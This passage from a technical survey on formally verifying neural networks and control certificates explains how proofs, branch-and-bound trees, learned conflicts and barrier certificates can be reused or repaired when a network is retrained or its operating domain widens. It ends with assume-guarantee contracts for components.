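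A developer could describe a broader domain with few numbers by using a design from some competition problems, which place a generative network that produces images in front of the network that analyses them. In one set, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. Widening the domain then means enlarging five ranges rather than thousands of pixel ranges. The ranges used in the competition are small, however. The generative network also becomes part of the world model, so a proof covers only the images it can produce, which may not include real fog.

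Memory, like time, limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Duong and colleagues tested two leading verifiers on image classifiers built from repeated blocks of layers, using a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Both verifiers ran out of memory on networks with more than nine blocks. The researchers could handle much deeper networks by verifying the parts of each network separately. Across 140 properties of seven networks, they verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers.

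Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead spread a network's weights over two processors. For networks with wide layers, this reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the verifier also adjusts the slopes of its straight-line bounds separately for each unit, and storing these slopes took more memory than storing the weights.

Large language models remain far beyond these methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that bounding the output of a transformer with 265,000 parameters took about 54 seconds for each input and the region around it, while large language models have billions of parameters. If a language model's operating domain consists of all texts up to a certain length, allowing one more token (a word or part of a word) multiplies the number of possible inputs by roughly the size of the vocabulary. *From Transformers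 to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier treating the model as a black box may have to try them all. Verification is practical only if the domain has structure the verifier can exploit, such as a fixed grammar for the permitted inputs.

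## Re-verifying after the network is retrained or the query changes

If a network is unsafe or performs badly on the added inputs, the developers have to retrain it. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for many inputs, so a correction for foggy images usually shifts the output for clear ones too. The old proof does not cover the retrained network, so the verifier has to check the old domain again as well as the added inputs.

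Cheng and Yan study the case where fine-tuning turns the old network f into f′, and the verifier must decide whether f′ is safe on both D_in and Δ_in. They consider a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, so the two networks behave alike on most inputs and parts of the old proof may still be useful.

### Checking stored bounds against new weights

The old proof's state abstractions, S₁ to Sₙ, also work for the retrained network if the new first layer maps every input in the enlarged domain into S₁, each later layer maps the previous layer's set into its own, and the last layer maps Sₙ₋₁ into the safe set D_out. Each condition involves a single layer and doesn't depend on the result of another check, so the verifier can check them in parallel.

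A check of a single layer can fail even when the network is safe. In the earlier example, the stored ranges are 0 to 3 for n₁ and n₂, 0 to 2 for n₃, and 0 to 12 for n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃). If retraining raises the weight on n₁ from 2 to 2.1, the values n₁ = n₂ = 3 and n₃ = 0 give 12.3, which is outside the stored range. But no input in the old domain produces those values, and checking both layers together gives a true maximum of 6. Cheng and Yan therefore let the developer drop some of the stored sets so that each check covers several layers, which makes the checks larger but more precise.

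In an experiment with a small lane-following vehicle, re-verifying the network after its weights changed took 37.52%, 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52% as long as a full verification. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation may have been considerably larger. When only the input ranges had grown, re-verification took between 0.16% and 5.27% as long as a full verification.

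### Branch and bound on a small network

A single chain of stored sets is often not enough to prove a property. Branch and bound then produces a proof with many cases, each with its own bounds.

Take the units n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) from the same example, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the network's output is n₁ + n₂ and must not exceed 3.5. A verifier can prove this as follows:

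1. The number entering each ReLU can be anything from −3 to 3, so both ReLUs are unstable. The verifier replaces each with the straight line above it, which is (z + 3)/2 for an incoming number z. The two lines add up to 3 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which reaches 4 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. This is too high to prove the property.
2. The verifier runs the real network on that input. The output is only 2, so this is a false alarm, and the verifier splits the problem into two cases.
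3. If n₁ is inactive, its value is 0 and the output equals n₂, which is at most 3. This settles the first case.
4. If n₁ is active, its value is exactly x₁ − 2x₂. Adding the straight line for n₂ gives 1.5 − 1.5x₂, which is at most 3. This settles the second case.

Every input makes n₁ either active or inactive, so the two cases together prove the property. The verifier computed three bounds, one for the whole problem and one for each case.

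In a harder problem, the verifier splits unsettled cases again on other ReLUs, and the cases form a tree. A tree with k splits has 2k + 1 nodes, each of which needs a bound. The k + 1 leaves are the cases that the verifier settled. In the worst case, it has to split on every unstable ReLU, and each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of leaves. To keep the tree small, verifiers estimate which split will tighten the bounds most.

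### Reusing the tree of cases

A ReLU is always either active or inactive, so the leaves cover every possibility regardless of the weights and inputs, and only the bounds have to be recomputed. Suppose the upper limits of both inputs rise to 1.1, and retraining changes the first unit to ReLU(x₁ − 2.1x₂). The bound for the whole problem, about 4.2, would again be too high, but the verifier can skip it and go straight to the two cases. The output is at most 3.1 if n₁ is inactive and at most 3.2 if it is active. These two bounds are enough to prove the property for the retrained network on the wider domain.

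With the original weights, the same two cases prove the property as long as the upper limits do not exceed 1.5. Above 1.5 the property is false. For example, x₁ = 1.6 and x₂ = −1 give an output of 3.6.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a tool called IVAN. It handles networks whose weights change while their structure, the input region and the property stay the same. Starting from the old leaves can save slightly less than half of the bound computations, because it skips only k of the 2k + 1 nodes. To save more, IVAN measures how useful each split was in the old proof. It looks at how much the bound improved in each of the two resulting cases and takes the smaller improvement. It uses these measurements in two ways:

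- **Pruning.** IVAN removes every split whose improvement was no greater than a set threshold. It keeps the branch below one of the two cases, the one whose bound had changed less, and discards the other branch. The remaining leaves still cover every possibility, because they no longer assume anything about the removed ReLU.
- **Reordering.** If a leaf needs further splitting, IVAN combines the verifier's usual estimate for each ReLU with the average improvement that splitting it brought in the old proof.

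Ugare and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and four ReLUs. The old proof has four splits and nine nodes, and verifying the altered network from scratch also takes nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves reduces this to five. The first split had achieved little, and removing it leaves a tree with three leaves, so three bound computations are enough to prove the property.

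IVAN was tested on trained networks whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 16 bits, a common way to make networks faster. It was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The gains came from hard problems, while easy ones became slightly slower. In the best case, pruning cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28, only 14 of which needed a new bound, and IVAN finished 43 times as fast. These 2023 results compare IVAN with verifiers of that time, so the savings with current tools may differ.

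In nine of ten comparisons on image classifiers, reordering the splits alone, based on measurements of which had helped before, saved more time than starting from the old leaves alone. Ugare and colleagues also tried giving a commercial optimisation program its old solution as a starting point, but this did not speed it up significantly.

### Looking for counterexamples first

If a retrained network is unsafe, a single counterexample proves it, so the order in which the verifier examines the leaves can greatly affect how long verification takes. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, a successor to IVAN that starts with the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive favours leaves deep in the tree, where fewer ReLUs are still approximated by straight lines, and leaves where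 the old network satisfied the property by only a small margin.

In one example, the old proof has four leaves at the same depth, with margins of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The altered network violates the property in the leaf with the margin of 0.5. Verification from scratch finds the counterexample after six bound computations, and IVAN finds it after three. Olive needs only one because it examines that leaf first.

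Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 altered image classifiers. It was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with a counterexample. When the property held, the two were about equally fast, as expected, since a proof has to cover every leaf regardless of order. A variant of Olive sometimes examines less suspicious leaves, in case the altered network differs too much from the old one for the old margins to be reliable.

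Ordering the cases also helps when there is no old proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar order to verification from scratch. On 690 problems, the method's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 25-fold for handwritten digits and 80-fold for small colour photographs. It was particularly effective on problems with counterexamples.

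### How similar the new network must be

The more the weights change, the less a stored tree helps. Ugare and colleagues tested this by changing every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10% and verifying 100 properties for each network. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to verification from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse took longer.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
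| Fully connected, digits | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Convolutional, photographs | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Wider convolutional, photographs | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Deeper convolutional, photographs | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

After a large change to the network, splits that tightened the old network's bounds may barely tighten the new one's. The verifier then starts with many unnecessary cases and has to split them further on other ReLUs. Ugare and colleagues note that even a 2% change to every weight alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does. The tree should therefore remain useful after light fine-tuning, but it might not after extensive retraining for a new kind of weather.

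They also proved how large a change to the last layer alone is harmless. Suppose the property limits a single output, and the old bounds stay within this limit by at least m in every leaf. Let η be the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer, and let δ be the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The output then moves by at most δη, so the old leaves still prove the property as long as δη ≤ m. For example, if m = 0.5 and η = 10, δ can be up to 0.05.

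Widening the domain at the same time leaves less room for retraining, because the added inputs can increase η and reduce the margin, both of which lower the permitted δ. Ugare and colleagues kept the input region fixed in all these tests, so they did not measure the combined effect.

### Conflicts learned during the search

IVAN reuses the list of cases, whereas Elsaleh and colleagues reuse the verdicts on them. Whenever a verifier proves that a case contains no unsafe input, the ReLU states that define it form a conflict, which is a combination of states that no unsafe input in the domain can produce.

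The verifier gives its conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be true at once. If the states chosen for a new case include every state in a conflict, the verifier can discard the case. If they include all but one, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite state to the one listed in the conflict, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

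Conflicts remain valid for any narrower query about the same network. Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of unsafe outputs in the old query, and let the new query use subsets X′ and Y′. A conflict in the old query is a combination of ReLU states that no input in X can produce together with an output in Y. Since X′ is contained in X and Y′ in Y, no input in X′ can produce those states together with an output in Y′.

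A verifier searching for the distance at which an image classifier's decision changes can reuse conflicts only from earlier attempts at larger distances. Reusing them made the search 1.35 times as fast on average, and the verifier finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit instead of 160.

The gain was larger for the spacecraft docking certificate, where each half of a divided input region inherits the conflicts of the whole. The average time per query fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up. The verifier settled all 491 queries that needed dividing, including two that the ordinary version had not finished. These savings came from only about eight recorded conflicts per query on average.

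When the domain is widened, reusing an old conflict can make a verifier miss a counterexample. As noted earlier, n₁ and n₂ are never positive together when both inputs run from 0 to 1, but both equal 1 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. Suppose the example network instead outputs the smaller of the two, computed as n₁ − ReLU(n₁ − n₂), and the output must not exceed 0.5. On the old domain, the output is always 0, and the verifier can record the conflict "n₁ active and n₂ active". If the inputs are then allowed to run from −1 to 1, the output can reach 1. Both units are active in every counterexample, so a verifier that kept the conflict would miss them all and wrongly report the network as safe.

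### What each by-product is worth on a wider domain

The same case can be both a leaf of a stored tree and a conflict. The tree is valid as long as its leaves cover every possibility, but a conflict's validity depends on the inputs and the weights.

| Change | Stored tree | Learned conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inputs | Every leaf remains proved | All remain valid |
| More inputs | Leaves still cover everything, but each needs a new check | Each must be checked on the added inputs |
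| New weights, same structure | Leaves still cover everything, but each needs a new check | Each must be checked on all inputs |

The verifier can further split a leaf that fails its new check, so the rest of the tree remains useful, but it has to drop a conflict that fails. Rechecking all the old conflicts can also take as much work as checking the leaves they came from.

For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, as Ugare and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. The resulting tree of splits covers a wider domain only if its outermost pieces extend to the new bounds. For example, if the verifier split a speed range of 0 to 20 m/s at 10 m/s and the range later widens to 0 to 30 m/s, the upper piece must then cover 10 to 30 m/s.

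De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested leaf reuse on growing input sets. They wanted to find out which parts of an image determine a classifier's decision. The verifier lets some pixels vary within fixed limits and checks that the decision stays the same. When a check succeeds, those pixels stay free to vary and the next check adds more, so it covers a wider set of inputs. The verifier starts each check from the leaves of an earlier one.

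On networks with 100 ReLUs, leaf reuse cut the average time per image from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for photographs, a speed-up of more than 1.7 times in both cases. On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, leaf reuse changed the average time by less than 2%. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helped in one check unlikely to help in the next. Storing too many leaves can also slow verification. On one of the larger networks, removing a cap of 25 stored leaves increased the average time from 613 to 786 seconds.

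Elsaleh and colleagues tried reusing conflicts on a similar task. They could pass conflicts to the next query only when a check had failed or timed out, because the verifier then fixed more pixels and so narrowed the query, which it did not do after a successful check. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts in checks that failed or timed out. For these images, the final explanations contained 844 features on average, compared with 849 without reuse.

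De Palma and colleagues gained more from reusing a near miss, the input from an earlier search that came closest to changing the decision. When more pixels can vary, their method changes only the new ones and keeps the rest as they were in the near miss. On the networks with 100 ReLUs, adding this search to leaf reuse cut the average time further, from 275 to 55 seconds for traffic signs and from 111 to 25 seconds for photographs. A developer who widens a domain could search for counterexamples in the same way before attempting a proof. If the search finds nothing, the verifier still has to check every leaf.

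## Updating safety certificates for systems that act over time

Stored cases, bounds and near misses help developers re-verify a network that answers one input at a time. For a system that acts over time, the most useful by-product of an old safety proof is the certificate, because finding a certificate can take longer than checking one, and developers can often keep most of the old one when only part of the environment changes.

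### Which condition a change can break

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use barrier certificates for systems that move in discrete steps. Such a certificate B has to meet three conditions, where λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1:

- Start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- Hazard condition: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
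- Step condition: B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state that follows x.

Together, these conditions keep B at or below zero forever, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. *BarrierBench* (2025) credits this theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004).

In the earlier example of the halved number, the certificate B(x) = |x| − 2 meets the step condition with λ = 1/2, because after one step B is at most half its old value. Each kind of change puts a different condition at risk:

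| Change | Condition that fails | Failure in the example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states up to 2.5 from zero | Start | B(2.5) = 0.5 | Use \|x\| − 2.5 as the certificate |
| Disturbance up to 1.2 | Step | From x = 2, B can rise from 0 to 0.2 | Use \|x\| − 2.4 |
| States from 1.8 outward become unsafe | Hazard | B(1.8) = −0.2 | Change the controller |

All three conditions concern individual states, so the developer has to recheck them only where something has changed. The developer can keep the old certificate when adding starting states where B ≤ 0 or unsafe states where B > 0. For example, the old certificate would still work if every state from 2.5 outward became unsafe.

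The effect of widening the domain also depends on whether the environment or the controller gains the new options. Alavi and colleagues distinguish robust certificates, whose conditions must hold for every input the environment can choose, from control certificates, which need only one suitable input in each state. Extra environment behaviour therefore makes a robust certificate harder to find, while a stronger brake or a wider steering range can only make a control certificate easier to find.

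### Dynamics that become unknown in one region

Suppose water spills in one room of a warehouse where a robot works. The developer knows which room is wet but not how the robot will move there. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of the old guarantee still holds, whatever happens in that room.

Their systems have random disturbances, so the guarantee is a probability. With probability at least ρ, the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state on the way. The certificate C is never negative and has its own three conditions:

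- C is at most 1 in every starting state.
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target, either C is already at least 1/(1 − ρ), or its expected value falls by at least a fixed positive amount at the next step.

A gambler's money behaves similarly. Someone who starts with 1 euro, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding 10 euros. In general, the chance of ever reaching an amount M is at most 1/M. The level of the unsafe states is M = 1/(1 − ρ), so C reaches it with probability at most 1 − ρ. If C never reaches that level, it keeps falling on average, and since it cannot fall below zero, the system must eventually reach the target.

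Now let m be the lowest value of C in the region where the dynamics have changed, and assume that every run entering this region fails. There are three cases:

1. If m is at least 1/(1 − ρ), a run that enters the region has already reached the level that the old proof counted as failure. The guarantee stays at ρ.
2. If m is lower but at least 1, every failure, old or new, requires C to reach m. This happens with probability at most 1/m, so the guarantee becomes 1 − 1/m.
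3. If m is below 1, the certificate no longer supports any guarantee.

In the first two cases, the retained probability is therefore the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m. The old conditions still hold outside the changed region, because each involves only the next step and neither C nor the dynamics there have changed. Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same certificate cannot give a better result without further information. For instance, the robot might stop in the changed region. C would then never decrease there, so the certificate would be valid only if it already classified those states as failures.

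The warehouse has nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. For the trip from room 4 to the neighbouring room 5, the original guarantee was 0.88, which puts the failure level at 1/0.12, or about 8.33. Room 2 borders room 5 but is not on the way. After a change in room 2, the guarantee falls to 0.70, which means the lowest value of the certificate C in that room is about 3.33, since 1 − 1/3.33 = 0.70. If C had been at least 8.33 throughout room 2, the robot would have kept the 0.88 guarantee, so the loss comes from a loose certificate as much as from the change in the room.

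Finding the exact minimum of a neural certificate is difficult, so VeRecycle divides the region into small cells and calculates a lower bound for each. An underestimate is safe but weakens the guarantee. If the best bound in room 2 were 3 instead of 3.33, the guarantee would be 0.67. An upper bound on the minimum shows whether finer cells could help.

Lutz and colleagues tested nine trips with changes in seven different rooms (63 tasks), and repeated them with five random seeds. Training and verifying a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, while VeRecycle took roughly a thousandth of that. For the two trips whose original certificates were tight, the average guarantee was 0.65 with VeRecycle and 0.53 from scratch. Starting a new search from the old certificate took about a tenth as long as searching from scratch and gave higher guarantees than VeRecycle on average.

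The robot can combine several certified trips into a longer route, whose guarantee is the product of the trips' guaranteed probabilities. After the change in room 2, the old route from room 0 to room 8 no longer has a guarantee because it passes through that room. An ordinary shortest-path program can find another route, through rooms 3, 4 and 7, without retraining any controller or certificate. The four trips on this route have guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, so the whole route has a guarantee of about 0.34.

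Across the seven possible locations of the change, the best routes had an average guaranteed success rate of 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.20 with certificates trained from scratch and 0.42 with searches that started from the old certificates. VeRecycle did worst when the change was in room 5 or 7, next to the destination, room 8. Both final trips into room 8 had loose certificates, so no detour could avoid the problem, and VeRecycle's average fell to 0.24, compared with 0.40 for searches that started from the old certificates. All these figures are lower limits under the most pessimistic assumption about the changed room, and the robot may do much better in practice, but few operators would accept a proved success rate of 38%.

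### New obstacles

When an obstacle appears on the robot's path, knowing the probability of hitting it is little help, because the controller has to learn to avoid it. A new obstacle is a new hazard rather than a widening of the operating domain, but a vehicle that enters new territory usually faces both.

Lv and colleagues confine the changes to a box around the obstacle, called the repair region. By default, it extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 gets a region from 0 to 5. The old controller and certificate still apply outside the region. Inside it, the system uses a local certificate and, if necessary, a different controller. The local certificate must meet the usual three conditions, where the starting states are those in which the system enters the region.

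The two certificates must also agree at the border, or the system could leave the repair region in a state that the old certificate does not cover. The step condition therefore has to hold across the border in both directions. Lv and colleagues multiply the local certificate by a positive scale α and check two inequalities:

- On entry, α times the highest local value just after crossing must be at most λ times the lowest old value just before crossing.
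- On exit, the highest old value just after crossing must be at most αλ′ times the lowest local value just before crossing, where λ′ is the local version of λ.

Suppose λ and λ′ are both 0.5. If the old certificate is always at least −4 before entry and the local one is always at most −0.1 after it, the entry condition requires 0.1α ≥ 2, so α must be at least 20. If the local certificate is always at least −0.3 before exit and the old one is always at most −3.5 after it, the exit condition requires 0.15α ≤ 3.5, so α can be at most about 23. Any scale α between these limits satisfies both conditions. The check is stricter than safety requires because it compares the worst values on each side, even if no single crossing has both.

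To find the local certificate, the method tries three stages in order of increasing effort:

1. Last-layer repair keeps the controller and reuses all but the last layer of an existing neural certificate, after stretching or shrinking the new region to match the old one. The certificate's value is then a weighted sum of known quantities, and only the weights are unknown. At any given state, each condition is a linear inequality in these weights, so a linear program can solve for them. The program checks a finite grid of states and adds margins large enough to cover the states in between.
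2. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, joint repair also adjusts the controller. The total amount by which the inequalities fail serves as the training loss, and the linear program runs again after each adjustment.
3. If time runs out, local retraining trains a new controller and certificate for the repair region only.

On one small control benchmark, B1, the original certificate had taken 616.6 seconds to produce. Lv and colleagues then added obstacles one after another. The table gives the times in seconds for the first three:

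| Obstacle | Last-layer repair | Joint repair | Border check | Total | Global retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.6 (failed) | 55.3 | 2.0 | 67.9 | 1,516.3 |
| Second | 10.3 | not needed | 3.2 | 13.5 | No result in 7,200 |
| Third | 11.2 | not needed | 3.1 | 14.3 | No result in 7,200 |

The method repaired the certificate for all five obstacles on all four benchmarks, whereas global retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle, and only on three benchmarks. In those three cases, local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The ratio was about 22 and 26 on two benchmarks but only 3.5 on the third, a car that has to climb a hill, where the method had to fall back on local retraining.

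The first repair usually takes the longest. For a pendulum, repairing the certificate took 932 seconds for the first obstacle and 83 to 86 seconds for each later one, because the method could start from a certificate it had already repaired. When Lv and colleagues started from the original certificate every time, neither last-layer nor joint repair succeeded for any obstacle on the pendulum or the hill-climbing car.

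The size of the repair region also affects whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. In a test with the hill-climbing car, last-layer repair took 11.9 seconds in a region of the default size. With 60% of the default margin around the obstacle, repair failed, probably because the car had too little room to avoid it. A 120% margin required joint repair and 95 seconds, and a 140% margin required local retraining, which alone took 402.5 seconds.

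After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. Some loss is expected because the original controllers were trained without these obstacles. For obstacles that stay in place, repair took less time than repeated intervention by a shield. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and every run succeeded. The shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573.2 seconds, and 97% of the runs succeeded.

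### What the developer gives up

VeRecycle leaves the controller unchanged but gives a weaker guarantee, while localized repair restores the full guarantee but worsens performance. VeRecycle needs only the location of the change, whereas localized repair needs the exact position of the obstacle and a correct model of how the system moves around it. That model includes no random disturbances, so the resulting guarantee of complete safety is not directly comparable with a probability of 0.70 for a robot on slippery floors.

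Lutz and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the easier method to decide whether the harder one is necessary. If the retained probability is still acceptable, the developer doesn't need to model the new dynamics or train anything. If it is too low, the calculation proves that the old certificate cannot guarantee a higher probability without more information.

Both methods depend on the change staying inside a known region. Localized repair also requires that the system never step directly from one repair region into another, because no border check covers such a step. Lv and colleagues recommend treating obstacles that are close together as one large obstacle. As a city street fills with parked cars and roadworks, the repair regions would merge and the repairs would increasingly resemble global retraining.

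### Enlarging the set of starting states

A developer may want a guarantee to cover more starting states in the same environment. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) extend the guarantee this way without retraining. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else and lower after every step, so it proves that the system settles at the target.

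The verifier first checks that V decreases throughout a square around the target. A single step could still take the system out of the square, so this check alone does not make the whole square safe. Let c be the lowest value of V in the band just outside the square where such a step could land. If a state inside the square has V below c, the next state does too, because V decreases, so the next state cannot lie in the band. The states in the square with V below c therefore form a certified region that the system never leaves.

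To enlarge the region, the verifier adds a ring around the square and checks V only there. If V decreases throughout the ring, the verifier adds another, stopping at the first failure. It then recalculates c for the largest verified square. Unlike the separate proofs for the braking car, these checks can be combined, because they all test whether the same function, V, decreases over a single step.

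For a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, the expansion increased the average certified area of the best type of network from 132 to 821, and the extra checks took 137 seconds. For a vehicle following a circular path, the network's area grew only from 13.6 to 24.2, while the area certified with a simple quadratic function grew from 12.1 to 55.8. The networks had been trained only inside the original square, and a function that fits the old domain closely may extend poorly beyond it.

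A certified region can grow while the system is running. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, simulate a drone with six state variables descending into a narrow slot. At each moment, a fallback controller must be able to return the drone safely to a certified region within five seconds. Initially, that region is a small set of states around a hover point at a height of 12 metres, so the drone stops descending at 8.64 metres.

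The method stores balls of states along the predicted return paths. Each ball leads into the next, and the last lies inside the already certified region. New balls never alter old ones, so every earlier proof remains valid. Three additions reduced the lower height limit for a drone at rest to 5.33, 2.36 and finally −0.49 metres, which put the goal at height zero within reach. By then the drone had stored 6,229 balls, and using them added at most half a millisecond to each control step. The simulation is not a complete proof, because Uzun and Daş assumed that the initial region was valid and checked the predicted paths only every 20 milliseconds.

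Other methods enlarge the region in similar steps. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) uses one verified region to establish a larger one, while allowing for uncertainty in the dynamics. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes an algorithm that first finds any valid certificate, then tries to enlarge the region it covers.

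Retraining can go further because it changes the controller as well as the proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small training region and extends it to the farthest states that successful runs pass through. The resulting certified regions were between 5 and 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods. But the developer has to verify the new controller on the old states too.

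### Systems with many state variables

Most of these experiments use very small systems. The warehouse robot's state is a pair of coordinates, and the pendulum and path-following vehicle in the ring experiments also have two state variables each. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but a trillion for six. Localized repair also scales poorly. Its default region is five times as wide as the obstacle in every direction, so it has 25 times the obstacle's volume with two variables and 15,625 times with six.

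The drone example avoids a grid over all six variables by storing balls only along the paths the drone might need. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead builds verification into training, by calculating with whole sets of states rather than samples. When the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the method did especially well on systems with many variables. If new certificates become this easy to compute, repairing old ones will save less work.

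### Rain

Rain reduces grip on almost every stretch of road and at every speed, so the developer has to recheck the step condition nearly everywhere. VeRecycle retains nothing useful here. The changed region includes the starting states, where C is at most 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero at best. In localized repair, the repair region would grow to cover the whole domain, so the developer would have to retrain globally.

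Adding the weather to the state does not solve the problem. The changed region would then be all wet states, and VeRecycle assumes worst-case behavior in every one of them. The retained probability therefore could not exceed the chance that the road stays dry for the whole trip. If it rains on one trip in five, the guarantee is at most 0.8, however well the car drives on wet roads.

Some effects of bad weather, though, are limited to a known part of the map, such as a flooded underpass or an icy bridge. The region can also be a range of speeds, since Lutz and colleagues allow any known set of states. If a car behaved unpredictably only above a certain speed on wet roads, and the certificate showed that the car rarely drives that fast, most of the guarantee would still hold.

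When a change affects every state, the old certificate still works only if it has slack. A certificate B has slack s if, from any state with B ≤ 0, the next value of B is at most −s. If rain moves the next state by at most δ, and B changes by at most L per unit of distance, the certificate still works as long as Lδ ≤ s. In the example with the halved number, the certificate |x| − 2 has no slack, because the system can go from 2 to 2. The certificate |x| − 2.5 has a slack of 0.25, since the system can go from 2.5 to at most 2.25, so it tolerates a disturbance of up to 1.25 everywhere. A developer who expects such changes should look for a certificate with plenty of slack, even if a tighter one is easier to find.

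*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) develops a related way to reuse one system's certificate for another system with different dynamics. The certificate can protect the second system if a controller can keep it close to safe states of the first and the developer adds a suitable margin. A certificate for a dry-road model could protect a car in the rain this way, but only for manoeuvres that the wet car can follow. If the dry model brakes at 8 m/s² and the wet car can manage only 4 m/s², the gap between them keeps growing while they brake, and a small margin can't cover it.

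In that case the developer needs a new certificate that covers both surfaces, and probably a more cautious controller. The old certificate may still be a useful starting point for the search. Starting from the old certificate made the search about ten times as fast in the warehouse, but only one room had changed there. A certificate trained on dry roads may help much less when the whole road is wet.

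## Dividing the guarantee among components

When a car's operating domain is widened to include rain, a certificate for the whole car may need rechecking almost everywhere, because it describes how the complete system moves. But rain affects only some components. It weakens the brakes and shortens the distance at which a camera reliably detects obstacles, while the program that calculates stopping distances runs as before. If engineers prove a separate guarantee for each component and derive the car's safety from those guarantees alone, they can keep every component proof that still holds in rain.

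### Contracts and the replacement rule

A contract is a pair (A, G), in which A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees in return. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) summarises a general theory of contracts, the subject of a later monograph, *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018). In the theory's most common version, A and G are sets of behaviours, and a behaviour is a record of how all the relevant variables change over time. A component M is the set of behaviours it allows. It implements the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee.

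The contract requires nothing where A fails. Adding to G all the behaviours that violate A therefore does not change which components implement the contract. A contract is called saturated if its G already includes all these behaviours. A saturated contract (A′, G′) refines another, (A, G), if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The replacement rule states that a component that assumes no more and guarantees no less can take the place of the old one without a new proof about the rest of the system. The proof is short:

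1. The new component M′ implements the refined contract, so M′ ∩ A′ ⊆ G′.
2. Since A ⊆ A′, every behaviour in M′ ∩ A is also in M′ ∩ A′, and therefore in G′.
3. Since G′ ⊆ G, all these behaviours are in G, so M′ implements the old contract too.
4. The proof about the whole system relied only on the old contract, so it also holds with M′.

Benveniste and colleagues prove a version in which several suppliers refine their contracts at once, without consulting each other. In their rule for combining two contracts, the system's operating domain comes from the combined assumption, which is the largest set that, together with either component's guarantee, ensures the other component's assumption. To widen the domain, the developer needs component contracts that make this set larger.

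Saturation matters when a component's own domain grows. Suppose a brake contract assumes a dry road and guarantees a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². New brakes give the same guarantee on dry roads and also guarantee at least 4 m/s² on wet roads. The new contract refines the old one because the old one, once saturated, allows anything on a wet road. Every dry-road proof therefore still holds with the new brakes. Without saturation, the new guarantee would look weaker, because it allows a deceleration of 4 m/s². *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives an equivalent test for contracts that are not saturated.

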